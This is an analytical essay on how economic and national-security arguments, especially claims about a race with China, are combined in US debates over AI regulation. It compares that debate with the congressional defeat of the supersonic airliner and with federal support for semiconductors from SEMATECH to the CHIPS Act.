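# Economic and National-Security Arguments in US Debates over Regulating and Pausing AI

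## How economic and security arguments are combined

American politicians, companies and campaigners often defend a technology policy by saying that it will both make the country richer and stop a hostile power from getting ahead. This combines an economic argument, about whether the policy will raise or lower American growth, jobs, profits or market share, with a security argument, about whether it will strengthen or weaken the United States against a hostile state or other threat. In a combined argument, each part supports the other. In current debates over artificial intelligence (AI), the hostile state is almost always China, and the two parts are linked because the same companies earn the revenue and build the systems that armies and intelligence agencies want.

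Economic and security arguments are combined to support very different policies. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties*, an article from April 2026, quotes members of Congress who all speak of a race with China but draw very different conclusions from it. Some legal scholars deny that any such race exists, but the phrase is routinely used on Capitol Hill. The White House has combined the two arguments to oppose regulation. Its 2025 AI Action Plan promised "broad economic and military benefits" to whoever has the largest AI industry and called for freeing companies from red tape. Representative Jake Ellzey, a Texas Republican, combined them to argue for investment, saying that "advanced energy solutions" for data centers would keep the country competitive with China. When the federal government provides the money, this becomes an argument for subsidies. Backers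 of the CHIPS Act of 2022, for instance, promised both factory jobs and a supply of computer chips that a war over Taiwan could not cut off.

Representative Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, combined economic and security arguments to support export controls, rules that ban or require a license for the sale of listed goods, software or services to foreign buyers. After the Trump administration allowed some less advanced AI chips to go to China, Meeks accused it of "ceding our advantages in the AI race and actively undermining our national security." Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, has combined the two arguments to support safety rules, saying that unregulated AI would wreck the American job market and so let China overtake the United States. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition is real but that people use the story of a race "to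 unlock" policies that should be judged on their own merits.

### The China argument, premise by premise

The most common version in debates over AI rules is the China argument, the claim that regulating American AI companies would let China overtake the United States. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, made this argument in May 2025 when he announced a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race," with executives from OpenAI, AMD, CoreWeave and Microsoft as witnesses. The way to beat China, he said in the committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), "is to outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations." He added that the growth of AI "will bolster our national security, create new jobs, and stimulate economic growth."

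Representative Jodey Arrington, another Texas Republican, was still making the argument in September 2026, at a festival in his home state, Foxhall and Dey (2026) reported in *U.S. should err on the side of AI innovation, U.S. Rep. says*. They also reported that a former chief executive of the jobs website Indeed called the argument false.

Cruz's statement is short because it leaves a good deal to the listener. Written out in full, it has four premises:

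1. The proposed rule slows American AI companies.
2. The delay lets China catch up.
3. A Chinese lead would cost the United States wealth and safety.
4. Nothing gained from the rule outweighs that loss.

If all four hold, Congress should reject the rule. Let *p* be the amount by which the rule raises the probability of a Chinese lead, *L* the loss the United States would suffer from such a lead, and *B* the rule's benefit. The China argument succeeds when *p* × *L* is greater than *B*. Cruz gave no figure for any of these. Anyone who says that America must win at all costs in effect treats *L* as unlimited, and then any rule that makes a Chinese lead even slightly more likely fails.

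Those who argue that regulation slows companies down point to Europe. Thierer (2025), a policy analyst, told a House committee that Europe had "decimated" its digital technology sector with over-regulation, and warned that over 1,000 AI-related bills had appeared in the United States in less than five months. Critics reply that the cost is small. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, an essay on the New York State Senate's website, called it "trivial for trillion dollar companies." Cruz's counterargument focuses on the burden on small companies. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*, from September 2025, he warned of a patchwork of rules that "only Big Tech, with its armies of lawyers and lobbyists, can navigate."

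The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* considered only rules aimed at long-term dangers such as hostile superintelligence, and judged their effect on the race "so small that even the sign is uncertain." The law professor Gilad Abiri goes further in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), arguing that clear rules can speed companies up by removing uncertainty about liability. Abiri acknowledges that much of the research behind that claim concerns environmental regulation. One review Abiri cites found that such rules can prompt innovation in cleaner technologies but that their effects on competitiveness are generally small. Both camps are therefore arguing by analogy, and neither Europe's internet companies nor American factories under environmental rules are a close match for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.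 The effect also depends heavily on the rule, since a duty to report safety tests costs a company far less than a halt to training.

The claim that delay lets China catch up depends on how long a lead lasts. At Cruz's hearing, Altman said the United States was ahead but China was not far behind. Cruz's side takes the narrow gap to mean that the country cannot spare a month. Abiri argues instead that a lead this brief is not worth trading safety for, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, add that a leader's progress often helps its rivals. OpenAI's release of o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024 showed everyone that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own, R1, four months later.

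Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technological leads last. Leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips have lasted for decades because they depend on factories and on know-how that is hard to copy. They also consider the best argument for a lasting AI lead, that a system able to improve itself would compound its advantage, but they doubt it because they expect hardware and electricity to set the limits. If they are wrong, a lead of a few months could matter a great deal, and the China argument becomes much stronger.

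The same premise also assumes that China will not hold back while America does. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin called this one of the biggest misunderstandings in the field. Murphy makes the same point, noting that China wrote some of the world's earliest AI regulations from 2021 to 2023. Opponents of American rules know about these regulations too. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, quotes a warning against "adopting regulations that China has put in place." Participants in the debate thus describe China both as a rival that rules do not slow and as a state whose rules Americans should be careful not to copy.

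After the hearing, Cruz told Fox Business that losing the AI race to China would be catastrophic and that the winner "will dominate the coming decades, both economically and militarily" (*China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*). This combines the economic and security arguments by treating both losses as results of a Chinese lead. Many Democrats agree. Arbel and Tokson quote Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, warning that a country behind on AI "will fall behind everywhere." Arbel and Tokson themselves think a lead is worth having but is no different in kind from a lead in any other global industry. Customers switch easily between AI models, so being first does not lock in a market, and even a very advanced system might not neutralize China's nuclear weapons.

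Abiri, Arbel and Tokson all argue that careless development is itself a security risk, because it could put biological weapons within reach of small groups or produce systems that nobody can control. On this view, much of the benefit of a safety rule is security, and the China argument has counted security only as a reason against regulation. Cruz does not claim that safety has no value. A later Senate Commerce Committee release, *‘We Must Do Both’*, takes its title from his own phrase about acceleration and managing risk. The absolute form of the premise is found more in slogans than in his position, though his May statement mentioned no benefits to weigh against the cost of regulation.

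In his June 2025 reply, an essay reported by Axios, Murphy called the idea that regulation will lose the race a "fraud" by companies that want profits. But he also wrote that America should of course want the jobs and political power that come with dominating the AI market. He thus accepts that a Chinese lead would be harmful but disputes that regulation would cause one. China's rules did not prevent DeepSeek from building a leading model, which Murphy takes as proof that regulation and innovation can coexist. Without rules, he predicted in extracts released by the Office of Senator Chris Murphy, "our nation will rot from the inside out, giving China a free lane." In the notation above, he is claiming that *p* is negative, meaning that regulation makes a Chinese lead less likely. He also said in a Paris speech that "Regulating AI isn't a gift to China," according to a summary by the Office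 of Senator Chris Murphy, *Murphy Delivers Speech on Dangers of Unregulated AI During CODEL to Europe*.

This argument also combines economic and security claims, and it has its own weaknesses. The DeepSeek example shows that some regulation is compatible with fast progress, but not that the rules Murphy wants would be. Rules to prevent job losses might well slow the companies that would otherwise automate those jobs. Defending regulation as the way to win the race also makes it harder for a senator to defend a rule that would make the country safer but reduce its lead. Murphy partly recognizes this, adding that he wants to beat China "not at any cost."

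### Framing, securitization and self-interest

Political scientists' most general term for moves like these is framing, which means presenting an issue so that some considerations count for more than others in the audience's judgment. Entman wrote in *Framing* (1993) that to frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient," or more noticeable and memorable. A frame can define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgment and recommend a remedy. His example was the Cold War frame in American news, in which a foreign civil war was the problem, communist rebels the cause, atheistic aggression the judgment and American support for the other side the remedy. Cruz's statement fits this scheme fairly well. The problem is that China may win, the cause would be European-style regulation, and the remedy is to remove restraints.

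Entman illustrated the power of framing with an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600. When the certain option was worded as "200 people will be saved," 72 percent chose it, compared with 22 percent when it was worded as "400 people will die." In politics, though, people usually hear more than one side. Dennis Chong and James Druckman, in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), tested opposing frames on urban growth and on an extremist group's right to rally. They found that the quality of a frame mattered more than how often people heard it, and that competition changed the effect of framing without removing it. The China argument should therefore be most persuasive where nobody offers a good rebuttal, and repetition alone should not make it persuasive.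 Representative Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, worried in January 2026 that the line about winning the AI race had become commonplace.

Entman also observed that critics who reject a dominant frame tend to go beyond what is considered acceptable discourse, and so have little influence on policy. Before the 1991 Gulf War, for example, American leaders argued over whether to fight now or try sanctions first, and hardly anyone argued for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Entman's observation helps explain why Murphy argues within the frame of a race. Arbel and Tokson reject that frame altogether, which is easier for them as law professors than it would be for a senator.

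Securitization is a narrower idea. In *Security* (1998), Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde argued that an issue becomes a security matter when someone declares it a threat to survival and an audience accepts the declaration. This lifts the issue above ordinary politics and justifies measures that people would otherwise resist. They treated the declaration as a speech act, an utterance that does something, "like betting, giving a promise, naming a ship" (quoted in E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*). The theory covers five sectors: military, environmental, economic, societal and political (Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept*, 2025). Because it includes the economic sector, a speaker can turn market share into a question of national survival, which makes the economic argument a security argument. Cruz's case fits the theory only in part, because he uses the language of catastrophe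 but wants ordinary legislation from Congress.

In his 1983 essay *Bootleggers and Baptists*, the economist Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, used the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays to explain who gains from regulation. Baptists lobbied for the laws on principle, while bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because they shut down the competition. Yandle had gone to Washington expecting businesses to oppose costly rules, but he found that some feared losing them. He concluded that regulation succeeds best when a public concern gives cover to a transfer of money. The two groups don't have to coordinate or even like each other, so they are a coalition in the broad sense of groups with different aims that support the same policy.

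Yandle was explaining why regulation survives, but the pattern also fits deregulation. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper that applies the theory to both, found that which kind of "Baptist" argument prevails varies greatly from one administration to the next. In AI debates, the security argument can serve as the "Baptist" argument. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting the idea of a race with China in newspaper ads and white papers. It also quotes an essay against safety regulation in which the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI." On the day of Cruz's hearing, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), the country's main business lobby, announced that "Senator Cruz is right." The commentator thezvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, complained that the "race" discussed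 there was mostly a race for chip makers' market share.

Evidence of who benefits from an argument is a reason to check its premises carefully, but it does not refute them, because a company can profit from a true claim. Companies that ask for safety rules may also want to burden their competitors.

### How a combination can change a vote

The simplest way to combine economic and security arguments is to use each to win different supporters. A legislator who cares little about company profits may vote for a bill because of China, and one who distrusts talk of foreign threats may vote for it because of jobs. Dan Cassino, who directs the Fairleigh Dickinson University poll, told Roll Call that the race with China could "activate" Republicans and make data centers more acceptable to them. He was doubtful about how far this would go, because voters were blaming data centers for their electricity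 bills and had not accepted a similar exchange of higher energy prices for security during the war in Iran. Adding arguments can also bring in supporters who later disagree with each other. Stephan Lang, a former American diplomat, described to Roll Call a tension between those who want to keep China from developing AI and those who want it to depend on American products. Both groups want to win the race, but they would vote differently on a bill about chip sales.

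Combining economic and security arguments can also make opposition look disloyal. Abiri describes a politics in which holding back from regulation has become a patriotic duty. One sign of this pressure is that Murphy said he wanted to beat China, and repeated it ("I do"), before he said "not at any cost." Senators who favored rules did something similar in the hearings of 2023 and 2024, where Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, spoke of "the American way of putting things in place." It is hard to know how many votes this pressure changes, since few legislators will admit they voted out of fear of looking weak.

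The third route is procedural. Congress assigns bills to committees by subject, and a committee can advance a bill or block it. A bill that treats AI chips as a commercial product would naturally go to a commerce committee, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee can claim one that treats their sale abroad as a security matter. In March 2026 that committee advanced a bill to require location checks on certain chips, and its chairman, Brian Mast of Florida, said it was about "winning the AI arms race." A security argument also makes it possible to add a provision to the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. A member who would reject the provision on its own has to think harder when that means voting against the whole defense bill. Elections affect which committees are receptive. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*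 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won both chambers that month, so Cruz and Mast will lose their chairmanships when the new Congress meets in January.

Four questions help compare such arguments across technologies as different as a supersonic airliner and a language model: who made the economic argument, who made the security argument, what the combination achieved (a law, money, a delay, or only a hearing), and which supporters it failed to keep. Sometimes one person makes both arguments in the same sentence, as Cruz did, and sometimes they come from two groups that have little contact with each other. A coalition that relies on both arguments can split when they support different policies, and the defectors usually show which argument mattered more.

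The last question is whether the forecast about the rival proved right. Every China argument contains such a forecast, as did earlier arguments about the Soviet Union, Japan and Europe, and years later it is often possible to check it against what the rival did. The check is most reliable when the United States went ahead with the policy that was supposed to let the rival win. If Congress heeded the warning and dropped the rule, nobody can observe what the rival would have done had the rule passed.

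## The supersonic airliner, 1963–1971: a competition argument that lost

In 1971 Congress stopped funding an American supersonic transport (SST), an airliner meant to fly faster than sound, despite warnings about foreign competition. Britain and France were still building Concorde, and the Soviet Union was still building the Tu-144.

Foreign competition started the American supersonic airliner program. *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971* (Bell, 1974), a history thesis based on congressional records and letters from members of Congress, found that American engineers in the 1950s expected a supersonic bomber, the B-70, to supply the technology for an airliner, as earlier bombers had for the Boeing 707. In 1960 a House committee defended the B-70 on military and commercial grounds, but the Eisenhower administration cut it back to pay for missiles. Britain and France merged their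 airliner projects in 1962. On June 4, 1963, Pan American World Airways reserved six Concordes, and the next day President Kennedy announced an American program in a speech at the Air Force Academy.

Kennedy asked manufacturers to pay a quarter of the development cost and promised that the government's share would not exceed $750 million. The Stanford Research Institute, whose market estimates his proposal used, had concluded that "there is no economic justification for an SST program." *The Supersonic Transport* (2019), an online copy of a chapter from Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel's 1974 book *Advice and Dissent*, reports this conclusion and is openly critical of the plane. The chapter says officials went ahead because they feared that foreign domination of the market would harm American prestige, the balance of payments and the aircraft industry. Kennedy did name three dangers that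 might justify changing or ending the program: technical problems that engineers could not solve, poor economics, and sonic booms that the public would not tolerate.

Boeing won the design competition in 1966 with a wing that swung back in flight, but abandoned that design in 1968 because the machinery was too heavy. The redesigned plane weighed 750,000 pounds, more than twice Kennedy's target, and the extra weight made its sonic boom louder. When President Nixon took office in 1969, he ordered two reviews. One panel reported that the foreign threat used to justify the program was not materializing, and a group led by the physicist Richard Garwin recommended canceling the contracts. Nixon continued the program anyway, saying, "I want the United States to continue to lead the world in air transport."

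### Jobs, exports and prestige

A pressure group of unions and companies ran full-page newspaper ads promising that the plane would create 150,000 jobs. Other estimates, which included jobs that new spending would create elsewhere, were as high as 400,000. George Meany, head of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, was the first witness for the plane at Senate hearings in March 1971. The promise of jobs mattered because aerospace was in a slump. Boeing's workforce in Seattle had fallen from 101,000 in 1968 to 55,000 at the end of 1970.

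The second set of numbers concerned trade. American companies had built 84 percent of the airliners in use outside the communist countries. William Magruder, who ran the SST program, expected the plane to bring in at least $17 billion in foreign trade over 20 years, and Treasury Secretary John Connally put the gain at up to $22 billion. Magruder's office also warned that the American share of the market would fall by 15 points if Europe succeeded with a family of aircraft headed by Concorde. Supporters added that taxpayers would recover their money through royalties once Boeing had sold 300 planes, and would earn $1 billion if it sold 500. Representative Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, told the House that the money was an investment and "not a subsidy nor a gift to the Boeing Co." But Brooks, who had studied the contract, said in the same speech, printed in the Congressional Record (1971),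 that the public would get its money back only if the finished plane met certain criteria, such as titanium construction.

The security argument rested mostly on prestige and industrial strength. The Air Force had an interest in the program, which promised to preserve the technology of large supersonic aircraft after the loss of the B-70. But Senator John Sherman Cooper, a Kentucky Republican, decided to oppose the plane after receiving assurances that it carried too little and burned too much fuel to be of use to the military. Two of the three rival governments were also American allies.

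In 1963 the country was still reacting to Soviet successes in space, and *The Supersonic Transport* describes a mood in which any field Americans did not lead looked like a possible threat to national security. By 1971 the airliner's supporters had to work harder to create that impression. The union and industry ad carried a picture of the Soviet Tu-144 and called it "the best that rubles could buy." Neil Armstrong, who had inspected the plane on a tour of the Soviet Union, called it a "fine looking aircraft" at an aviation lunch in New York.

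### The coalition against the plane

Organized opposition to the airliner began over its noise. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversaw the program, subjected the 300,000 residents of Oklahoma City to eight sonic booms a day for five months. At the end, 73 percent of those polled thought they could learn to live with booms of that strength, but more than 15,000 people had complained and almost 5,000 had filed claims for broken glass and plaster. The planned airliner's boom would have been louder than those in the test. In March 1967 William Shurcliff, a physicist in Boston, and John Edsall, a Harvard biologist, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom. Shurcliff ran it from home in the evenings, and membership reached about 4,000. Newspapers widely reprinted his "bang zone" maps of the areas that regular flights would disturb.

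The environmental case broadened as the movement grew. Friends of the Earth helped turn Shurcliff's handbook on the boom into a paperback that sold more than 100,000 copies. Garwin testified that one SST would make as much airport noise as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. Russell Train, the chairman of Nixon's own Council on Environmental Quality, warned in May 1970 that a fleet of 500 supersonic planes could add water vapor to the stratosphere, warm the surface and destroy some of the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. Scientists disagreed about these possible effects, and Bell concluded that the uncertainty helped the opponents because supporters could not rule the damage out.

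William Proxmire, a Wisconsin Democrat, had been attacking the program in the Senate since 1963 because of its cost. He objected that if the government paid the whole bill, it would end up directing private companies' engineering and finances, a creeping "nationalization." The following year the Johnson administration agreed to raise the government's share of development costs from 75 to 90 percent. A conservative could share Proxmire's complaint, and some House Republicans made it too. H. R. Gross of Iowa suggested letting the British and French take the risk and copying their design if it worked.

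Economists disputed the job and trade forecasts. The Coalition Against the SST, which united the environmental and other groups, and two aides to Senator J. William Fulbright persuaded fifteen prominent economists to publish statements against the plane. They ranged from Milton Friedman, who advocated free markets, to John Kenneth Galbraith, who favored a large role for government. Wassily Leontief of Harvard estimated that the program would soon create fewer than 3,000 jobs and would need 10 to 15 years to reach 200,000. Friedman accused the government of "demonstrable fallacies" about trade. The official figures counted the planes Boeing would export but left out the money American passengers would spend abroad. Paul Volcker, then a Treasury undersecretary, wrote to Proxmire that an American SST would worsen the balance of payments, but added that a viable foreign SST would change his assessment.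 Much of the trade argument therefore depended on whether Concorde would sell.

Opponents of the American supersonic transport (SST) doubted that Concorde would succeed. Clark MacGregor, a Minnesota Republican, complained in 1966 that Congress was spending lavishly on the speculation that it would. Paul Samuelson, a Nobel laureate, told senators in 1971 that Concorde was a lemon and that the government should cut its own losses. He said that if having wasted $800 million was a good reason to continue, having wasted $1.8 billion would be an even better one. Karl Ruppenthal, a Stanford professor and former airline pilot, argued that demand was really for comfortable, efficient short-haul planes, and that concentrating on the SST would leave that market to others. The economist George Eads, then at Princeton, answered a government map of each state's expected subcontracts with a map showing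 that all but a few states would pay more in taxes than they got back.

In Yandle's terms, the coalition was nearly all Baptists, with few obvious bootleggers. One member who switched to opposing the plane, John W. Davis of Georgia, represented a district with a large Lockheed plant, and Lockheed had lost the contract to Boeing. But Davis cited the need for mass transit as his reason.

### How Congress voted

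Proxmire's attempts to cut the airliner's funding lost badly in the Senate, by 31 to 58 in 1966, 19 to 54 in 1967 and 22 to 58 in 1969. Warren Magnuson, a Democrat from Boeing's home state of Washington who chaired the Commerce Committee, boasted after the 1967 vote that he could have won over half of Proxmire's supporters if he had needed them.

In 1970 the administration asked for $290 million for the plane, as the Vietnam War was straining the budget and the first Earth Day was making the plane an election issue. The House kept the program alive in May by 176 to 162 on a procedural motion, by Bell's count. The Senate cut all the money in December. After a filibuster, the two chambers reached a compromise to fund the program through March 1971 and then hold a separate vote.

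By then a new House rule put members' names on record when they voted on amendments, so they could no longer vote for the plane quietly while claiming to oppose it. That March, the House first voted 217 to 204 to strike the funds, according to Voteview's database of congressional votes (*92nd Congress > House > Vote 14*). The House repeated the vote the same day, and the Senate followed within a week.

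| Date | Chamber and question | Result | Known party split of votes against the plane | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec. 3, 1970 | Senate: delete all funds | 52–41 | 34 Democrats, 18 Republicans | Bell |
| Mar. 18, 1971 | House: strike funds, second vote | 215–204 | 131 Democrats, 84 Republicans | Voteview; Bell |
| Mar. 24, 1971 | Senate: restore funds | 46–51 | 17 Republicans among the 51 | Voteview; Time |
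| May 12, 1971 | House: revive the program | 201–195 | – | Voteview |
| May 19, 1971 | Senate: strike the revived funds | 58–37 | – | Voteview |

Nixon fought for the plane but lost the votes of more than a third of Republican senators. Time's *How the SST Died* reports that he telephoned Cooper and wrote to Margaret Chase Smith, a Maine Republican, that he was keeping open a naval shipyard on her state's border. She showed the letter to reporters and voted no. In May, House supporters tried to continue the program with the $85 million set aside for closing it. Nixon's *Statement About House Approval Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program* (The American Presidency Project) praised them for protecting workers' jobs and the country's "technological leadership." The Senate ended their effort a week later.

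The economic objection seems to have changed more votes than the environmental one. In 1974 Bell wrote to nearly 400 current and former members of Congress, and among those who had switched to opposing the plane, more gave economic than environmental reasons. Several still hoped that someone would build it. Fewer than three in ten members gave usable answers, and they were recalling votes from three or four years earlier. But members on both sides also gave the environmental campaign much of the credit, and Bell concluded that neither objection would have been enough alone. The environmentalists turned a routine appropriation into a national issue, and the cost gave Republicans who liked the plane a reason to vote against it.

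### The forecast and the later record

Supporters had predicted that foreign SSTs would capture a large market and that American airlines would have to buy them. Representative Jim Wright of Texas switched to supporting the plane because "someone was going to build it." Foreign SSTs were built, but the large market never appeared. Pan American gave up its Concorde options in January 1973, and no American airline bought one. Concorde carried paying passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only Air France and British Airways took it into their fleets, with 14 aircraft between them. The Soviet Tu-144 did worse. One crashed at the Paris Air Show in 1973, and Aeroflot flew passengers on the type for only about seven months, from November 1977 to June 1978, on a route inside the Soviet Union.

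This is strong evidence against the forecast, though the test was not entirely fair. The 1973 oil shock, which few people voting in 1971 foresaw, raised the price of fuel, and supersonic planes burn a lot of it. American policy also shrank Concorde's market. The FAA soon barred commercial planes from making sonic booms over land, and in 1975 the House voted on an amendment to keep foreign SSTs out of federally funded airports, according to the League of Conservation Voters (1975), an environmental group that grades members of Congress on their votes. Concorde's failure also doesn't prove that Boeing's larger, faster plane would have failed. Still, airlines had ordered only 122 of the American planes, according to HistoryLink, an online encyclopedia of Washington State history, and taxpayers needed 300 sales to get their money back.

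The broader warning about Europe proved more accurate. The family of aircraft that worried Magruder's office included the A300, an ordinary subsonic jet from the new European manufacturer Airbus. In 2003, the year Concorde retired, Airbus delivered more airliners than Boeing for the first time. The United States had lost more than the 15 points of market share that Magruder's office had feared, but to the kind of plane that Ruppenthal had said airlines wanted. Funding the SST would not obviously have prevented that.

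Nobody built a fleet of 500 supersonic airliners, so the worst environmental forecasts were never tested. The job losses were far smaller than the advertised gains. Time's *Half a Wing for the SST* reported that Boeing laid off more than 5,000 workers after the March vote, and HistoryLink puts the total at 7,500.

### Stopping a subsidy and restraining a company

The SST is an encouraging precedent for people who want to slow AI, but their task is harder. Boeing needed new public money every year, so opponents could end the program by keeping Congress from approving it. Nixon wanted the plane but could not save it. A pause on privately financed AI would need a new law, which a president could veto.

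The coalition would also be hard to reassemble. Senators Len Jordan of Idaho and Robert Packwood of Oregon, both Republicans who turned against the SST, argued that private industry would have built the plane if it made economic sense. That argument supports refusing a subsidy, but it also supports leaving a company alone when it is spending its investors' money. Friedman could join Galbraith in 1971 because nobody was asking him to support a restriction. Doubts about demand are also a weaker argument against AI, because AI companies already have paying customers, whereas in 1971 no airline had yet carried a passenger on an SST.

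The FAA's ban on sonic booms over land is a closer parallel than the vote on Boeing's funding. The ban restrained private airlines as well as public projects, and it dealt with a nuisance that people could hear from their own homes. Opposition to data centers, which also comes from voters of both parties, resembles the ban more than the vote.

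## Government support for semiconductors, from SEMATECH to the CHIPS Act

Supporters of Boeing's airliner had a weak security argument because the plane had little military use. American makers of semiconductors, the chips that process and store data in computers, had a much stronger one, since modern weapons depend on chips. They twice won public money by arguing that their industry mattered to both prosperity and defense. In 1987 Congress agreed to pay about half the cost of SEMATECH, a research consortium meant to help American companies catch up with Japan. In 2022, largely out of fear of relying on Taiwan, it passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which paid companies to build chip factories in the United States.

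### Japan's memory chips and the 1986 trade agreement

In the late 1970s Japanese companies began to take over the market for dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the chips computers use for working memory. The American share fell from 70 to 20 percent between 1978 and 1986, while Japan's rose from under 30 to about 75 percent, according to Irwin's *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* (1996), an economist's history of the dispute. American executives blamed Japanese subsidies, a closed Japanese market and dumping (selling goods abroad below cost). Irwin thinks they exaggerated the Japanese government's role. Many Japanese chip makers had close ties to large banks, so they could keep building factories through recessions that made American companies cut back. A slump in 1985 drove all but two American companies out of selling DRAM on the open market. Falling demand caused three-quarters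 of the industry's lost revenue that year, and lost market share caused the rest.

The security argument contributed little to the government's decision to help the industry with trade. In a longer account, Irwin describes a divided government. The Central Intelligence Agency worried about dependence on foreign chips, but the Pentagon stayed neutral, partly because some of its officials wanted cheap Japanese parts and good relations with an ally. The National Security Council opposed any trade action against Japan. The Reagan administration acted mainly because the trade deficit was growing and it feared Congress would pass a harsher trade bill.

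In a 1986 agreement with the United States, Japan promised to end dumping. In a secret side letter, it also acknowledged the American industry's expectation that foreign companies would hold slightly more than 20 percent of the Japanese market within five years. When Japanese companies were slow to comply, President Reagan put 100 percent tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese goods. Japan's trade ministry then pressed its chip makers to cut production, which raised prices and gave them a windfall. They reportedly made $1.2 billion in 1988 on a single type of memory chip.

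American computer makers had to pay the higher prices. IBM, Hewlett-Packard and others formed a lobby against the dumping rules in 1989, and the two governments dropped the rules from the agreement in 1991. Baldwin (1994) concluded in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* that the price floor harmed American industry more than Japanese industry. The market-share target worked better, since the foreign share of the Japanese market reached 20.2 percent at the end of 1992.

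### How the Pentagon came to fund SEMATECH

A research subsidy did not set chip makers against their customers in this way, and the security argument for one succeeded. In February 1987 a task force of the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, published *Defense Semiconductor Dependency*. The task force argued that American forces relied on better technology to beat larger armies, and that this technology depended on electronics and therefore on chips. Companies could lead in chips only by making them in large volumes, and only commercial customers bought enough of them. American companies were losing those customers, so the task force expected that the armed forces would soon need foreign suppliers.

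The Pentagon bought less than 10 percent of the world's chips by value, so it could not sustain the industry with its own orders. If the task force was right, the military needed American chip makers to succeed commercially. But the task force also conceded that buying foreign chips was not a critical problem as long as the United States could switch to domestic sources in time. It also called it a "gross oversimplification" to blame the industry's decline on unfair competition alone.

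The task force asked the Pentagon to give a manufacturing consortium about $200 million a year for five years. Its chairman was Norman Augustine, president of the defense contractor Martin Marietta. The U.S. Senate's *Issues Confronting the Semiconductor Industry* (1987) lists him as a witness on March 3, 1987, the same day as Robert Noyce of Intel, who spoke for the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA). The two men were asking for much the same thing.

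According to *The Tunnel at the End of the Light* in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the Reagan administration at first opposed the SEMATECH consortium as inappropriate industrial policy (government support for a chosen industry). Congress created it anyway through the annual defense authorization act, and Reagan signed the bill. The law allowed the Pentagon to contribute up to $100 million a year, half of what the task force had wanted, and required companies to match it. Federal support lasted about eight years.

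Funding SEMATECH through the Defense Department made it easier for a free-market administration to accept, since few conservatives objected to military research. The Pentagon was also already the largest federal funder of chip research. The program's terms limited the government's role. SEMATECH worked on manufacturing methods and could not sell chips, Congress initially committed money for only five years, and the companies, not the Pentagon, chose the projects. Its 14 members, all American-owned, each paid 1 percent of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million.

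The Pentagon was in some ways an odd choice to fund Sematech, since it had little experience with technology that had to be cheap enough to sell. Webre (1987), an analyst at the Congressional Budget Office, pointed this out in a study for Congress, *The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech*. He expected the military to benefit over the long term but thought the larger gains would come from spreading better manufacturing methods through the economy. He also warned that such a program could become an entitlement for uncompetitive industries.

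### Did SEMATECH work?

By 1992 American chip makers seemed to have stopped losing ground to Japan, but it was unclear how much SEMATECH had helped, according to *Federal Research*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit agency. The dollar had also fallen, the trade agreement had weakened Japanese competition, and demand was moving from memory chips to microprocessors, which American companies were better at designing.

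In *High-tech R&D subsidies*, Irwin and Klenow (1996) asked the narrower question of whether membership changed how much companies spent on research and development (R&D). They considered two reasons for joining. Companies might join to commit themselves to research that would also benefit competitors, and that each would otherwise leave to someone else. In that case, spending should rise, and a subsidy could be justified. Or they might join to share results, so that 14 companies did not each do the same work. In that case, spending should fall, and Irwin and Klenow argued that companies would have had enough reason to cooperate without public money.

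Irwin and Klenow used financial records from 71 American companies for 1970 to 1993 and estimated an equation of this form:

R&D ÷ sales = *a* × membership + *b* × (last year's R&D ÷ sales) + company, year and age effects

The company effects account for lasting differences between firms, and the year effects for booms and slumps that hit everyone. The coefficient *a* then measures the change in members' research spending relative to that of other companies, which was roughly minus 1.4 percentage points of sales. Members had sales of $20.7 billion in 1991, so this was a cut of about $300 million a year, or 9 percent of the industry's research spending. The paper interprets this as evidence that members were saving money by sharing research.

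The study could not show SEMATECH's effect on companies outside it, and its data covered only 6 of the 14 original members. Companies also chose whether to join, so members may have differed from other companies in ways the equation did not control for. The estimates for investment and productivity were too imprecise to show whether SEMATECH had raised either.

Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, later found more serious problems. Twelve of the study's 71 companies were not directly involved in making chips, and the published version had swapped two sets of results, so a coefficient reported as minus 1.04 should have been minus 0.01. After extending the data to 1998 and adding 46 companies, they still found that SEMATECH probably reduced members' research spending somewhat, but their estimates were very uncertain. They also rejected the inference about subsidies, arguing that sharing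 can make a follow-up project worth starting, and that research can be worth more to society than to the companies that pay for it, even when competitors cannot copy it.

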